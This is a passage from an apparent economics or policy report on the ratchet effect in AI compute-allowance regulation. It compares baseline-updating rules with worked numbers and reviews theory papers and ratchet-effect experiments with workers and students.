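The models in the early papers cover only two years. *Dynamic contracting with limited commitment and the ratchet effect* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2020) studies an employer and a worker whose relationship can last indefinitely. The worker is either productive or unproductive, and the worker's costs never change. In each period the employer offers a short list of contracts, each specifying the quality of the work and the pay for it. A worker who rejects them all leaves for good.

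The logic resembles the window in the compute example. A productive worker who poses as unproductive saves the difference in costs on every later unit of work, while an unproductive worker who poses as productive bears that difference for one period and then quits. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the ideal quality for an unproductive worker is q, the employer can separate the two and keep both only if the discount factor is no higher than 1/(1+q). For q = 0.5, that limit is about 0.67. Yearly contracts at an interest rate of 10% give a discount factor of 0.91, which is above the limit, so the employer would have to learn the worker's type in some other way or not at all.

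Gerardi and Maestri then show that, as the parties become very patient, more elaborate ways of learning gradually don't help either. Depending on its initial beliefs, the employer either offers everyone the same contract in every period and never learns anything, or offers a contract that only a productive worker will accept, and the unproductive worker leaves at once.

Suppose the contract for everyone earns the employer $3 million a year, and the demanding contract earns $4 million from a productive worker and nothing from an unproductive one. The employer drops the unproductive type if it thinks the worker is more than 75% likely to be productive. An employer that could commit would need to be more confident than that before dropping anyone, because it could also keep both types on different terms.

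This result depends on refusal ending the relationship. When Gerardi and Maestri let the employer make new offers after a refusal, patient parties can reach many outcomes, including some in which the employer earns almost as much as it would with full commitment. The worker can turn down a bad contract and wait, which partly protects it from an employer that uses what it has learned.

### Learning in bad times

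In all these models the value of the secret stays the same from year to year. *Progressive Learning* (Acharya and Ortner, 2017) lets it vary. At the start of each period, both sides see how much the agent's work is currently worth to the principal, but the agent's cost is private and fixed.

In a two-period version with invented numbers, the work costs an efficient agent $2 and an inefficient one $6, and it is worth $4 to the principal in bad times and $8 in good times. The second period counts twice as much as the first, and the principal believes there is less than a one-third chance that the agent is efficient. If times are bad now, an efficient agent who hides its type expects to gain $4 if good times follow, because the principal will then pay $6 for work that costs it $2. With a 25% chance of good times, hiding is worth 2 × 0.25 × $4, or $2. An offer of $4 covers this and the $2 cost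 of the work, so the efficient agent accepts and reveals its type, while the inefficient agent refuses because the work costs it $6. With a 75% chance of good times, hiding is worth $6 and the offer has to be $8, which the inefficient agent would accept too. The principal then makes an offer that neither type accepts, and work that an efficient agent could do profitably is not done.

Acharya and Ortner find that, over an unlimited horizon and under natural assumptions about the shocks, the principal learns only when productivity is low, and may learn gradually over several such periods. In some cases it eventually learns everything, but in others it stops short, at a point that can depend on which shocks came early. They assume that conditions tend to persist, and mostly consider agents who don't randomise. They select the equilibrium that is best for the principal given that it can't commit.

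For a compute regulator, the nearest equivalent to bad times is a glut. If spare allowance were worth $0.5 million a unit and everyone expected that to last, keeping its efficiency secret would be worth $200 million to the efficient developer instead of $1.2 billion, so staging a false demonstration for $500 million would no longer make sense. An industry that expects each unit of compute to become more valuable is in the opposite position, and in Acharya and Ortner's model, good future prospects stop the principal from learning.

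### When nobody knows how hard the task is

In the models so far, the firm knows its own type from the start. At the frontier of AI research, a developer may know little more than the regulator about how much compute the next advance will take. Bhaskar (2014), in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*, studies a two-period job whose difficulty neither side knows. Both sides start with the same beliefs and learn from the results, but only the worker knows how much effort went in.

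That is enough to create a ratchet effect. Suppose both sides expect a developer that works hard on efficiency to need about 80 units of compute. If it secretly does less of that work and needs 90, the regulator concludes that the task is harder than it thought and sets next year's allowance accordingly. The developer knows it caused part of the excess, so it expects some slack next year. To prevent this, the regulator must reward low compute use more strongly this year. But with a stronger reward, the developer gains by overdoing its efficiency work, collecting the money, and leaving if next year's allowance is too tight.

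Bhaskar shows that no first-period contract can balance the two temptations so that the worker chooses a definite level of effort between the minimum and the maximum, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Bhaskar also describes related work with George Mailath in which the worker can only work or shirk. There, the difficulty of getting consistent effort grows at least in proportion to the length of the relationship.

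The sharp result comes from the worker's all-or-nothing choice between staying and quitting. If the worker's alternatives are uncertain and only the worker knows what they are, quitting becomes probabilistic and intermediate effort is possible again. Intermediate effort is also possible if both sides can sign a binding contract for the whole period, so that the worker cannot leave and the employer cannot change the terms.

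Recent work has moved on to principals who deal with several agents at once, which is closer to a regulator's situation. Examples are *Turning the Ratchet: Dynamic Screening with Multiple Agents* (Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei, 2024, revised 2025) and *Grouping agents with persistent types* (Malcomson, 2025).

### Which assumptions fit AI developers

The assumption that the parties are patient fits AI regulation well. The large developers expect to exist for many years, and with yearly revisions of the allowance their discount factor is about 0.9. That puts them closer to the patient parties in Gerardi and Maestri's model than to a firm that would reveal its private information for a modest bonus. More frequent revisions would worsen the ratchet effect, since each period would matter less relative to all the later ones.

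The models' treatment of exit fits AI developers less well. In most of the models, a firm that quits gets a fixed payoff and the regulator gets nothing. A developer can move new investment, researchers and models abroad fairly quickly, but it can't easily move data centres it has already built, and it may lose customers at home. It therefore probably has a lot to lose by leaving, which helps a regulator that wants to reward disclosure. Similarly, Laffont and Tirole mention a result by Baron and Besanko that different types of firm can separate in the first year if the firm has committed to stay and the regulator has committed only to treat it fairly.

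A departure would also hurt the regulator, because the developer's compute would then lie outside the cap. In the employer example, suppose that losing an unproductive worker cost $4 million a year instead of nothing. The employer would accept that loss only if the chance of a productive worker were above 87.5%, up from 75%. A regulator of three or four large developers would be even more reluctant to lose one if that removed a large share of the compute it could control. Developers that know this can expect generous allowances for everyone, and the regulator learns little about who needs them.

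Developers also have bargaining power because there are few of them, whereas most of these models let the regulator make take-it-or-leave-it offers. But according to Bhaskar, Malcomson showed in 2013 that full separation is still impossible when the principal doesn't hold all the bargaining power, as long as the two sides would deal with each other efficiently once the types were known.

For AI, the least realistic assumption is that efficiency never changes. Training methods improve quickly, and rivals copy them or find their own. If the efficient developer in the compute example expected everyone to catch up within two years, its 40 spare units would be worth about $208 million today instead of $1.2 billion. The regulator could pay that much without tempting an inefficient developer to take the money and leave, if leaving would lose that developer $800 million. The cost of getting developers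 to disclose their efficiency may therefore depend mostly on how long they expect an advantage to last, which probably only they can estimate well.

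## Theory: updating rules compared

A regulator that revises compute allowances by formula has to decide which past years count, and whether to look only at each developer's own record or at its rivals' too. These choices determine how much future allowance a developer earns by using one more unit today. The present value of that allowance is S, which makes it possible to compare the rules directly. For any rule that ties allowances to past use,

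S = p × [w₁βG + w₂(βG)² + w₃(βG)³ + …]

Here w₁ is the amount that one extra unit of use adds to the allowance after one year, w₂ is the amount it adds after two years, and so on, all before growth. If allowances depend only on the developer's own past use, the weights add up to one. The developer then eventually gets the whole unit back, and without growth it is worth less than p only because of the delay.

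The table gives S as a multiple of the allowance price. The last column assumes that the price is constant and that the regulator scales past use up by 25% for each year elapsed.

| How the regulator sets the allowance | 10% interest, no growth | 20% interest, no growth | 10% interest, 25% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last year's use | 0.91 | 0.83 | 1.14 |
| Average use over the last three years | 0.83 | 0.70 | 1.30 |
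| Average use over the last five years | 0.76 | 0.60 | 1.49 |
| Use five years ago | 0.62 | 0.40 | 1.89 |
| Use ten years ago | 0.39 | 0.16 | 3.59 |
| One quarter last year's use, three quarters last year's allowance | 0.71 | 0.56 | 1.92 |
| One quarter last year's use, three quarters the original schedule | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Average of four developers' use last year | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

### Fixed schedules

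Under a fixed schedule, the allowance is the starting baseline multiplied by the growth factor once for each year since the scheme began. Nothing the developer does can change it, so S is zero.

The drawback is that the schedule gradually stops matching what developers need. Suppose two developers start with 100 units each, and five years later one needs 40 and the other 200. If they can trade, the first sells its spare units and the compute still goes where it is most useful, but the seller earns a large income because its needs fell. If they can't trade, 60 units sit idle while the second developer goes short. Rehdanz and Tol (2004), in *On Multi-Period Allocation of Tradable Emission Permits*, expect this kind of mismatch to cause substantial redistribution in carbon markets over the long run, and think governments are therefore likely to move to more recent data.

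### Last year's use

At the opposite extreme, next year's allowance equals this year's use times the growth factor. Each extra unit used this year adds one unit to next year's allowance, worth 0.91p, or $2.7 million at the earlier allowance price of $3 million.

The incentive is a little weaker if the regulator fixes the industry total and divides it in proportion to use. A large developer that uses more then lowers the allowance everyone receives per unit of use, including itself. With four equal developers, an extra unit of use gains a developer three quarters of a unit of allowance, worth 0.68p.

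Rehdanz and Tol call this rule "rolling grandfathering" and study it over two periods with a fixed total and free trade. In their numerical example, five companies each emit 20 tonnes of carbon and differ only in the cost of cutting emissions. Each company receives allowances for 19 tonnes in the first period, and the average falls to 18.5 in the second. As in the closed system described earlier, updating raises the allowance price, nearly doubling it in the first period, but doesn't change how much each company cuts. Each company's total cost over the two periods also stays the same, although they found this by simulation and could not prove it.

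The change is in who holds the allowances afterwards. The company that can cut emissions most cheaply sells allowances in the first period and receives 17.8 tonnes in the second, while the company with the highest costs buys them and receives 18.9. Under a compute cap, the buyers would be the developers that gain most from extra compute, probably the leaders. They would pay for their larger baselines through the higher allowance price, so they wouldn't be richer, but their share of the official baselines would grow every year.

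### Averages and lags

Averaging use over several years lowers S only modestly. One year's use then counts for only a third or a fifth of the next allowance, but it stays in the average for three or five years. A three-year average lowers S from 0.91p to 0.83p, and a five-year average lowers it to 0.76p. In the running example, protecting a unit would still be worth about $2.3 million under the five-year average, more than twice what it costs to burn one.

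Averaging helps more when the shortage will be brief. Suppose the developer cannot trade, has spare compute this year and expects allowances to be tight next year only. Under a three-year average, burning a unit protects only a third of a unit next year, worth $0.91 million today, so the developer leaves the unit idle. Under a one-year baseline, it would burn the unit. If it expected two tight years, burning would be worthwhile under the three-year average too. Averaging also means that a fire or a late chip delivery in one year reduces the next allowance by less.

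A lag delays the effect of today's use instead of spreading it out. In *The Ten-Year Rule* (2005), Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues proposed that the European carbon market update its baselines gradually, always using ten-year-old data. They argued that such a long lag would have little or no effect on present behaviour and capture most of the efficiency of a permanent baseline.

That depends heavily on the interest rate. At 20%, a unit of allowance ten years from now is worth 0.16p, which is close to their description. At 10%, it is worth 0.39p, or $1.16 million in the running example, so a developer that expected allowances to stay scarce would still burn its spare units. Burning would become unprofitable only if the lag reached twelve years at 10%, or seven years at 20%.

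A longer lag strengthens the incentive, instead of weakening it, whenever allowances grow faster than the interest rate and keep their price. If allowances are to rise by 25% a year and the baseline is five years old, the regulator has to multiply the old figure by about 3.05 (1.25⁵). A unit used today then brings 3.05 units in five years, with a discounted value of 1.89p. With a ten-year lag, the value is 3.59p. Åhman and colleagues were writing about a carbon cap that would become stricter, in which case a lag does weaken the incentive. If the cap shrank by 2% a year, a ten-year lag would leave only 0.32p.

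A price that fell by 12% a year would cancel this effect, as it does under partial updating. The reversal therefore matters most if demand for compute grows as fast as the cap, which might well be true for AI developers.

A more basic problem with a long lag is that some firms in a young industry may not have existed in the reference year. A ten-year lag in 2026 would refer to 2016, before Anthropic existed. The regulator would need a separate rule for newcomers, which could be among the largest firms it regulates.

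### Partial updating

The effect of partial updating depends on what supplies the part of the baseline that doesn't come from the latest use.

If the rest comes from last year's allowance, as in the formula used earlier, an update weight of 0.25 leaves S at 0.71p. Reducing the weight lowers S slowly. At 10% interest, the regulator would have to cut the weight to about 0.011 to bring S down to a tenth of the allowance price. The baseline would then take about 62 years to move halfway to a developer's actual use, so it would hardly differ from a fixed schedule.

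If the rest of the allowance comes from the original schedule, the same weight of 0.25 gives S of only 0.23p. An extra unit of use adds a quarter of a unit to next year's allowance and then drops out of the calculation. In the running example that is worth about $0.7 million, too little to justify wasting a unit. Even with 25% growth, S rises only to 0.28p. The drawback is that three quarters of each allowance stays tied to the original shares permanently, even for developers that have shrunk or left the field.

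The two rules could be worded almost identically, and a negotiator might not notice the difference. "Three quarters of the existing allowance" could mean three quarters of last year's figure or of the original schedule, and the first reading leaves an incentive three times as strong as the second.

### Baselines taken from other developers

The regulator could also base each developer's allowance on the average use of several developers. With four developers, one extra unit of use adds a quarter of a unit to each allowance, so the developer that burned it gets back 0.23p and its rivals get the rest. A developer that would rather not help its rivals has even less reason to burn compute. If the regulator leaves each developer's own use out of its average, the direct gain disappears.

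A developer can still gain from using up a spare unit in two ways. First, if its rivals use up their larger allowances, its own allowance rises a year later, so it recovers part of the unit. Second, if all four developers use up their spare units, everyone's allowance rises, and with so few firms they could settle into doing this without an explicit agreement. The regulator can remove both gains by fixing the industry total in advance.

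These rules are mechanical. A regulator with more discretion would compare developers to judge how much compute a particular one really needs, which can weaken or strengthen the ratchet effect. Meyer and Vickers (1997), in *Performance Comparisons and Dynamic Incentives*, show that which happens depends on what the firms have in common.

Suppose half of the variation in a developer's compute use reflects its lasting needs and half reflects temporary luck. A regulator that sees only this developer's figures should put a weight of 0.5 on last year's use and the rest on its prior estimate. Now suppose the regulator also sees a rival's use, and the two developers' lasting needs have a correlation of 0.8. The rival's use helps the regulator estimate this developer's needs, so the best weight on the developer's own use falls to about 0.40. The developer then has less influence over its next allowance,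 which weakens the ratchet effect.

If instead the two developers' luck has a correlation of 0.8, the comparison makes the regulator's judgment more accurate but gives the developer more reason to manipulate its use. A chip shortage, for example, might hold back both developers in the same year. The rival's figure then helps the regulator remove the effect of the shortage, which makes the developer's own figure a clearer sign of its needs and raises the best weight on it to about 0.60.

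In AI, the shocks that developers share are probably a mixture of lasting and temporary ones. Training methods spread between companies and shift everyone's lasting needs together, which favours comparing developers with one another. Shortages of chips and power affect everyone temporarily, which counts against comparison. A regulator could avoid the problem with temporary shocks by committing to a simple average of rivals' figures instead of trying to extract a better estimate from them, but this would treat developers in different circumstances alike.

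### Banking unused allowance

If developers can bank unused compute, their next allowance is the amount set by the formula plus what they saved. Unused compute is then worth something to them, which competes with the incentive to burn it.

The developer with 100 units needs 80 this year and 110 next year. Under a rule that sets the allowance at last year's use, it will have 100 units next year whether it burns or banks the spare 20. Banking lowers its formula allowance to 80, but the 20 saved units make up the difference, and the developer avoids spending $20 million on pointless jobs. If the rule adds 25% growth to last year's use, the developer will have 125 units after burning and 120 after banking, both more than the 110 it needs.

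Without growth, a banked unit is worth at least as much as the future allowance that burning it would earn, so nobody burns compute just to protect a baseline. When growth exceeds the interest rate, banking may not be enough to prevent this. Under partial updating with a weight of 0.25 and 25% growth, burning brings in 1.92p and banking brings in 0.91p. The difference is about $3 million, which is more than the $1 million running cost.

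A regulator trying to pace AI may still dislike banking, because a developer that saved 20 units a year for five years could use 200 in the sixth, twice its normal allowance, and might put them all into one very large training run. The regulator could limit the balance or cancel part of whatever a developer banks. If spare units cannot be sold and allowances will stay scarce, a regulator that bases allowances on last year's use without growth could cancel up to 37% of each banked unit before burning became more attractive than banking. With partial updating at a weight of 0.25, it could cancel up to 58%.

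Borrowing from future years is riskier than banking. Kling and Rubin (1997), cited by Rehdanz and Tol, found that firms free to bank and borrow produced and polluted too much in the early years. A regulator that wanted to delay AI development could allow banking and forbid borrowing. Even then, updated baselines could draw compute use towards the early years, as described earlier.

### Rolling carry-over

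Regulators of water and energy networks face the concealment form of the ratchet effect. They cap a company's prices, often for five years, and then reset the cap based on the company's costs. Under a five-year cap, a company keeps a saving made in the first year for five years but one made in the last year for only one, so it has reason to delay savings until just after a reset. At 10% interest, it keeps about 38% of the value of a permanent saving made in the first year and 9% of one made in the last.

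A rolling carry-over lets the company keep each saving for the same number of years, whenever it makes the saving, so it has no reason to wait for the reset. If that number is five, the company keeps only 38% of the benefit.

A regulator could apply this to compute. Suppose it promised the efficient developer from the earlier example, which needs only 60 of its 100 units, that it could keep the other 40 for five years after proving this. The promise would be worth $455 million, compared with $1.2 billion for hiding its efficiency forever, so a developer confident of its lead would still hide it. But if the developer expected rivals to find the same method within five years, it would gain nothing by hiding. The carry-over therefore has to last at least as long as the typical lead, and the regulator has to tolerate the spare compute during that time.

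A five-year lag has the same effect for compute use. A developer that permanently needs fewer units keeps its old allowance for that year and the next four, whichever year the saving begins.

### Why regulators update anyway

Even if a fixed schedule leaves no bad incentive, one reason to choose another rule is that algorithms and chips improve too unpredictably for anyone to set a schedule for AI compute ten years ahead with much confidence. This is a strong argument for revising the total, but a much weaker one for revising each developer's share. Åhman and colleagues similarly distinguish updating the base year from tightening the overall cap.

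Entry and exit raise harder problems. Under a fixed schedule, a new developer must buy every allowance it uses, while established companies received theirs for free. In a perfect market this wouldn't matter, because a company that uses a free allowance gives up the money it could have made by selling it. But a start-up may struggle to raise the money to buy allowances, and Åhman and colleagues think that limits on firms' access to capital may justify giving newcomers free allowances from a reserve.

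Governments also dislike paying companies that have closed. Åhman and colleagues report that most EU member states took allowances away from closed plants or made the owner transfer them to another plant, and conclude that this harms efficiency. If closing a failing laboratory meant giving up its allowance, a developer with 100 units worth $300 million a year would have reason to keep it open at a loss of almost that much. If the developer could keep the allowance after closing, the money could help it leave the field, which a regulator worried about racing might welcome.

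Some firms would move abroad instead of closing. Allocation based on current activity gives them a reason to stay, because activity at home earns allowances. Böhringer and Lange (2003), in *Economic Implications of Alternative Allocation Schemes for Emission Allowances*, compared output and emissions as the basis for allocation when firms can't control the permit price. Basing allowances on output protected production and jobs in energy-intensive industries at a distinctly lower cost. Basing them on emissions also subsidised output, but made emitting cheaper too. For AI, allocation by customers served would keep business at home with less incentive to use compute for its own sake, though developers might then serve customers at a loss to build up their baselines.

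The argument about windfalls may be the most powerful politically. If a cap cuts emissions by 5% and each further tonne costs steadily more to cut, the free allowances are worth 38 times what the cut costs the industry. Åhman and colleagues put the value of the EU's allowances at about €38 billion a year in 2005 and compared a long-lived right to them with the US government's nineteenth-century land grants to railways. They argue that compensation made sense for investments that predated the policy, but that the case weakens as those assets wear out, typically by 3% to 15% a year. AI chips probably lose value faster than power stations, so the case for compensating a developer based on an old baseline would weaken sooner.

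Auctions avoid most of these difficulties. Nobody receives allowances for past conduct, so S is zero, newcomers and established developers pay the same price, and a developer that shrinks simply buys less. Åhman and colleagues suggest that moving to an auction over ten years might be better than their own lagged baseline. But companies resist paying for allowances they could have received for free. At the example price, a developer using 100 units would have to pay $300 million a year. Free allocation was critical to winning acceptance for the American sulphur dioxide market.

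### Making the promise credible

A fixed schedule works only if developers believe it. Suppose they think there is a chance h each year that the regulator will scrap the schedule and set new baselines from the latest year's use. A unit used today then raises next year's allowance with probability h, and the gain lasts until another reset. Adding up the discounted gains gives

S = p × h/(r+h)

This is the formula for partial updating without growth, with the chance of a broken promise in place of the update weight. If developers see a 10% chance each year that the regulator will break its promise, their incentive is the same as under a rule that updates by 10% every year, and S is 0.50p. At a 5% chance, S falls to 0.33p, which just covers the $1 million cost of burning a unit in the running example. A promise with a 95% chance of surviving each year has a 40% chance of failing within ten years.

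A statute is harder to change than an agency's policy. The EU's carbon market directive prohibited regulators from redistributing allowances during a trading period based on what firms did in that period. The European Commission also said that the allocation for 2008 to 2012 had to rely on data from before 2005, so that firms could not gain by emitting more. Together, these rules covered conduct both during a trading period and before the next one, but the second rule lasted only as long as the Commission's guidance did.

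A statute can also last because companies that hold a valuable right under it will fight to keep it. The American sulphur dioxide programme based allowances on the fuel burned from 1985 to 1987, and when the government rewrote the rules in 2005, it kept the same baseline for decades ahead. A statutory commitment is therefore probably most credible when the danger is that a regulator will take allowances away, and least credible when companies want more.

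Under a treaty, other governments can object to a change, but the treaty usually sets only each country's total and lets the country divide it. A government could therefore honour its national cap and still revise its developers' allowances every year. If the treaty based future national caps on past national use, governments themselves would have a reason to let their developers waste compute.

Multi-year periods help only if the regulator chooses the base years carefully. Suppose allowances are fixed for five years, and the allowance in each of the next five years equals use in the last year of the first period. Each unit used in that last year then earns the developer a unit in each of the next five years, together worth 3.79p, or about $11.4 million. Buying an allowance and using it to run a worthless job costs $4 million, so every developer would try to do it. If the regulator instead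 averages use over the whole period, S falls to between 0.52p in the first year and 0.76p in the last. Picking the base year at random after the period ends gives the same expected values but more risk for the developer.

The regulator might instead revise allowances only after events that no developer controls, such as a change in the performance of the best chips. But the figure it most needs, the rate at which algorithms improve, comes from the developers. An industry-wide trigger reduces their influence without removing it. If the efficient developer with 40 spare units revealed its method, and the regulator then cut the industry total by 40 units spread over four equal developers, the efficient developer would lose ten units. This would cost it $30 million a year instead of $120 million.

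The regulator could also choose not to learn how much compute each developer uses. Auditors would see a developer's full records but tell the regulator only whether the developer had stayed within its allowance, along with a total for the industry. The regulator then could not base an allowance on that developer's compute use, but it would also lose information that it might want for safety reasons.

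Governments can come under pressure to delay even a written schedule as its date approaches. EU law ends free carbon allowances by 2034 for industries that the carbon charge on imports protects. CE Delft's *Delaying the phase out of free EU ETS allowances* (2026) estimates that a delay would cost EU governments up to €90 billion in revenue between 2026 and 2040 and would probably have little effect on the carbon price or on emissions. Companies could also make windfall profits. The schedule doesn't depend on any one firm's conduct, but if industries learn that governments postpone deadlines for those that aren't ready, they have a reason to stay unprepared.

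Laffont and Tirole point to changes of government and to new technologies that are costly or impossible to describe in a contract in advance. New technologies may be the more serious problem for AI. If a developer stayed within its allowance but produced a dangerous system by some unforeseen method, few people would want the regulator to keep its promise.

The regulator could prepare for this by separating the two decisions. It could have the power to block further training or release of a particular model, but not to change the developer's allowance because of that model. The developer would still have reason to hide a dangerous model, but it would no longer fear losing compute for every improvement it revealed.

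## Laboratory and workplace experiments

The theory assumes that firms foresee how their conduct today will change their later terms, and act accordingly. Field data rarely settle whether they do, because outsiders don't know how much a firm could have produced. Experimenters do know, because they either assign each subject an ability or observe a comparison group whose later terms don't depend on its current output. Such experiments are rare. In *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, Cardella and Depew (2016) knew of only four earlier ones that tested directly for the ratchet effect.

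### Hiding ability from an employer

In 1931 the sociologist Stanley Mathewson described tyre workers who had raised their piece-rate earnings to $12 a day. The company cut the rate, and the workers then took care to earn no more than $7. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, turned this situation into a game for 159 engineering and business students in France. In the game, a firm rented a campus food stand to a worker, who kept the takings. One worker in three had high ability. A computer played the rest, using a simple strategy that everyone knew.

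The firm had to charge a rent of 15 units in the first week. It then saw whether the worker's output was high or low, and chose a rent of either 30 or 66 for the next two weeks. An able worker earned 35 units in the first week by producing a lot and 22.5 by producing little. Over the following two weeks, an able worker earned a total of 70 units if the rent was 30 and 34 units if it was 66. If the firm chose the higher rent only after seeing high output, an able worker earned 69 units over the three weeks by showing their ability and 92.5 by hiding it.

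The students first played five rounds that ended after one week. In these rounds, able workers in the group that later played without competition chose low output 4% of the time. They then played 20 rounds of the full game, with a new partner each time, and hid their ability by choosing low output 61% of the time. Firms charged the high rent 92% of the time after high output and 12% of the time after low output. A less able worker would refuse the high rent, so charging it was more profitable only if the chance of facing an able worker was above 45%. After low output that chance was only about 23%, so firms were right to charge the low rent.

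Charness and colleagues then introduced competition. In one version, two firms made offers to each worker, and in another, each firm could choose between two workers. The table gives average earnings per round in experimental units, worth one euro cent each.

| | No competition | Two firms per worker | Two workers per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers who hid their ability | 61% | 0% | 12% |
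| Firms charging the high rent after high output | 92% | 30% | 94% |
| Firms charging the high rent after low output | 12% | 5% | 46% |
| Able worker's earnings | 80 | 104 | 44 |
| Firm's earnings | 47 | 23 | 51 |

When two firms competed for each worker, the second firm had not seen the worker's output, so its best choice was to offer the low rent. The first firm had to match that offer or lose the worker. Some firms still offered the high rent, but able workers who had revealed their ability received at least one low offer 97% of the time.

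With two workers per firm, able workers revealed their ability even though the firm almost always raised the rent. Hiding it was no longer worthwhile, because a firm that saw low output might approach the other worker first (37% did) or charge the high rent anyway. Given how often firms made each choice, an able worker could expect about 69 units from high output in the first week and 62 from low output.

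The result without competition comes from only 14 students who played able workers. Four of them never hid their ability, one seemed to choose almost at random, and the other nine hid it nearly every time after the early rounds. Still, able workers hid their ability 52%, 59% and 74% of the time in the three sessions without competition, and never more than 27% of the time in a session with it. The stakes were tiny, since hiding gained an able worker about 16 cents a round. The game also allowed only two levels of output, so players couldn't make the small exaggerations that Laffont and Tirole expect.

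### Practice, stakes and context

Chaudhuri (1998) found little sign of the ratchet effect in an earlier two-period game. Most of his agents revealed their type at once, and the principals often didn't use the information, so the agents would have gained little by hiding it. Charness and colleagues suggest that the game was complicated and its instructions too abstract for subjects to understand it.

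Cooper, Kagel and colleagues (1999), in *Gaming Against Managers in Incentive Systems*, tested some of these explanations in China. Their subjects were students and working managers who had dealt with planners. One player ran a firm and chose its output, and another played the planner, who saw the output and then chose the firm's next payment schedule. Efficient firms tended to hold output down to avoid a harder target, but play moved only gradually towards pooling, in which efficient and inefficient firms produce the same amount, and never fully reached it.

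The managers learned in much the same way as the students, so job experience alone did not make them strategic from the start. Raising the stakes fivefold produced significantly more strategic play in the early rounds. Describing the game in terms of planners and managers, instead of in neutral language, made the managers play more strategically but hardly affected the students. The managers evidently had useful knowledge but applied it only when they recognised the situation, which a developer negotiating a real compute allowance would easily do.

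Field and laboratory experiments in Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2025), *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality, and Effort Provision*, suggest that people can also miss an incentive altogether when a complex pay scheme hides it. Workers put in more effort than fully rational workers would have, which made the scheme more efficient. Hiding even a small part of the incentive changed behaviour a lot, and cognitive ability affected which workers noticed it. A regulator probably couldn't rely on a complicated updating rule to hide incentives from a company, which can pay someone to work out what a unit of use is worth.

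### Envelopes and trees

In the games so far, subjects picked their output from a list. Cardella and Depew instead paid students at Texas Tech University 20 cents a letter to stuff fundraising letters into envelopes for the university's alumni association, over two ten-minute periods. The 42 students in the comparison group, whose rate would not be cut, averaged 34.6 letters in the first period. Another 45 learned beforehand that anyone who finished more than 29 letters in that period would earn only 10 cents a letter in the second.

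Their average fell to 29.4. In this group, 71% finished 29 or fewer, against 24% in the comparison group, and 36% stopped at exactly 28 or 29, against 2%. A typical student who could do 34 letters and then 44 would earn about $14.60 by stopping at 29 and $11.20 by working at full speed. Unlike the concession-stand workers, these students had no practice rounds in which to discover the ratchet, but they didn't need any because the instructions stated the threshold and the penalty, much as a published updating formula would.

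The same experiment tested what happens when the employer judges workers as a group. Students worked in groups of seven, and everyone's rate fell if four or more of them passed 29 letters. Each student could work at full speed and hope that others would hold back. The average was 33.5 letters, statistically indistinguishable from the comparison group. But when Cardella and Depew let other groups talk for three minutes before starting, those groups averaged 31.7 letters, and 53% of the students finished 29 or fewer. Students could not enforce any agreement they made, because they worked behind screens and the experimenter counted the letters privately.

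Cardella and Depew think that firms in a regulated industry would be unlikely to coordinate in this way, for fear of competition law, so a regulator that judged the industry as a whole might face a weaker ratchet effect than theory predicts. That supports basing allowances on industry-wide figures. The argument is weaker for an AI industry of three or four large developers, particularly if they run the pacing scheme through their own association and have to meet regularly. Cardella and Depew also acknowledge that a rule based on how many people pass a threshold is easier to coordinate around than one based on the group's average.

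Holding back reduced later output. Students who faced the individual threshold finished 39.8 letters in the second period, compared with 44.6 in the comparison group. Some of them were by then working at the lower rate, so Cardella and Depew ran another group in which everyone dropped to 10 cents regardless of their earlier output. That group finished 43.6 letters. The remaining gap of about 9% is a low estimate of what the students lost by practising less. If the same holds for AI research, a developer that actually postpones efficiency work to protect its allowance will also be worse at that work later, while one that does the work and hides the results will not. A developer that uses up spare compute on extra experiments would get extra practice.

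The best evidence from a real workplace comes from a tree-planting company that pays by the tree and sets the rate according to the difficulty of the ground. Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, had planters start new ground at a trial rate. The company told them it would raise the rate if their average productivity over the first few days was lower than on similar ground where it had committed to a rate. Planters were 20% to 40% less productive without the commitment. The drop was smaller when they had less time left to benefit from a higher rate, as Weitzman's formula would predict.

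This effect is large, and it was found among experienced workers earning their normal pay. The planters held back even though the company judged average productivity, while the silent groups of envelope-stuffers did not. One likely reason is that the planters worked together for days and could talk. The experiment also comes closer than the others to what a developer might do if a regulator set allowances by need, because in both cases looking less productive earns better terms.

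*Piece-rate cuts and ratchet effects* (Shearer, 2022) reports an experiment in which workers started on a piece rate well above their usual one, knowing that it might be cut. The rate was later cut but stayed above the usual level. This design helps in studying the ratchet effect because workers who are still better paid than before have less reason to slow down out of resentment. Cuts in a compute allowance could provoke the same resentment, and a regulator would find it hard to tell whether a firm was protesting or trying to influence its future allowance.

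### Burning compute to protect a baseline

All of these experiments tested concealment. None gave subjects an allowance that would shrink if they left part of it unused, so they provide no direct evidence that people would waste compute, or anything else, to protect a baseline. They also did not test the numerical predictions for the different updating rules, including the prediction that a small update weight does little to weaken this incentive when allowances carry over.

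The results show that many people will give up something now for better terms later, and the rate of return was similar to that in the running compute example. In the concession-stand game, an able worker who hid their ability gave up 12.5 units in the first week for 36 more later, about 2.9 for each unit given up. In the compute example, a developer whose next allowance equals this year's use spends $1 million to waste a unit of compute and protects allowance worth about $2.7 million. Able workers hid their ability 61% of the time, so a company with spare compute and a tight year ahead would probably waste compute to protect its allowance.

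These findings may not fully apply to compute allowances. Working slowly saves effort, so envelope-stuffers and tree-planters benefited from holding back even before their terms improved, whereas burning compute only costs money. People may also dislike obvious waste more than quietly doing less, although a developer might not think of an experiment of doubtful value as waste.

A direct test would be cheap. Students could play developers with 100 units each and needs that change from round to round. Allowances could follow a fixed schedule in one group, depend on the previous round's use in another, and depend on a five-round average of use in a third. The experimenter could then add trading, banking or a few minutes of conversation. If subjects burned much less than the formulas predict, the case for avoiding updated baselines would weaken.

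### One regulator, or several

Competition among employers eliminated workers' concealment of their ability in the laboratory because able workers could get good terms elsewhere. A compute cap has no direct counterpart when one regulator sets every allowance. A developer that shows it can manage with 60 of its 100 units can't go to a second regulator that would still give it 100. Competition between developers for customers or researchers doesn't help either, because a developer's rivals don't set its allowance. A market for allowances only lets the developer buy back the units the regulator has taken away.

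Rival jurisdictions could provide the missing competition if developers could move cheaply enough. In the earlier example, hiding its efficiency was worth $1.2 billion to the developer. If moving abroad would cost it $2 billion, the home regulator could cut its allowance without driving it out, and the developer would still have reason to hide its efficiency. Since a developer can't easily move its existing data centres, the threat of leaving probably does more to protect its growth than to protect its current allowance.

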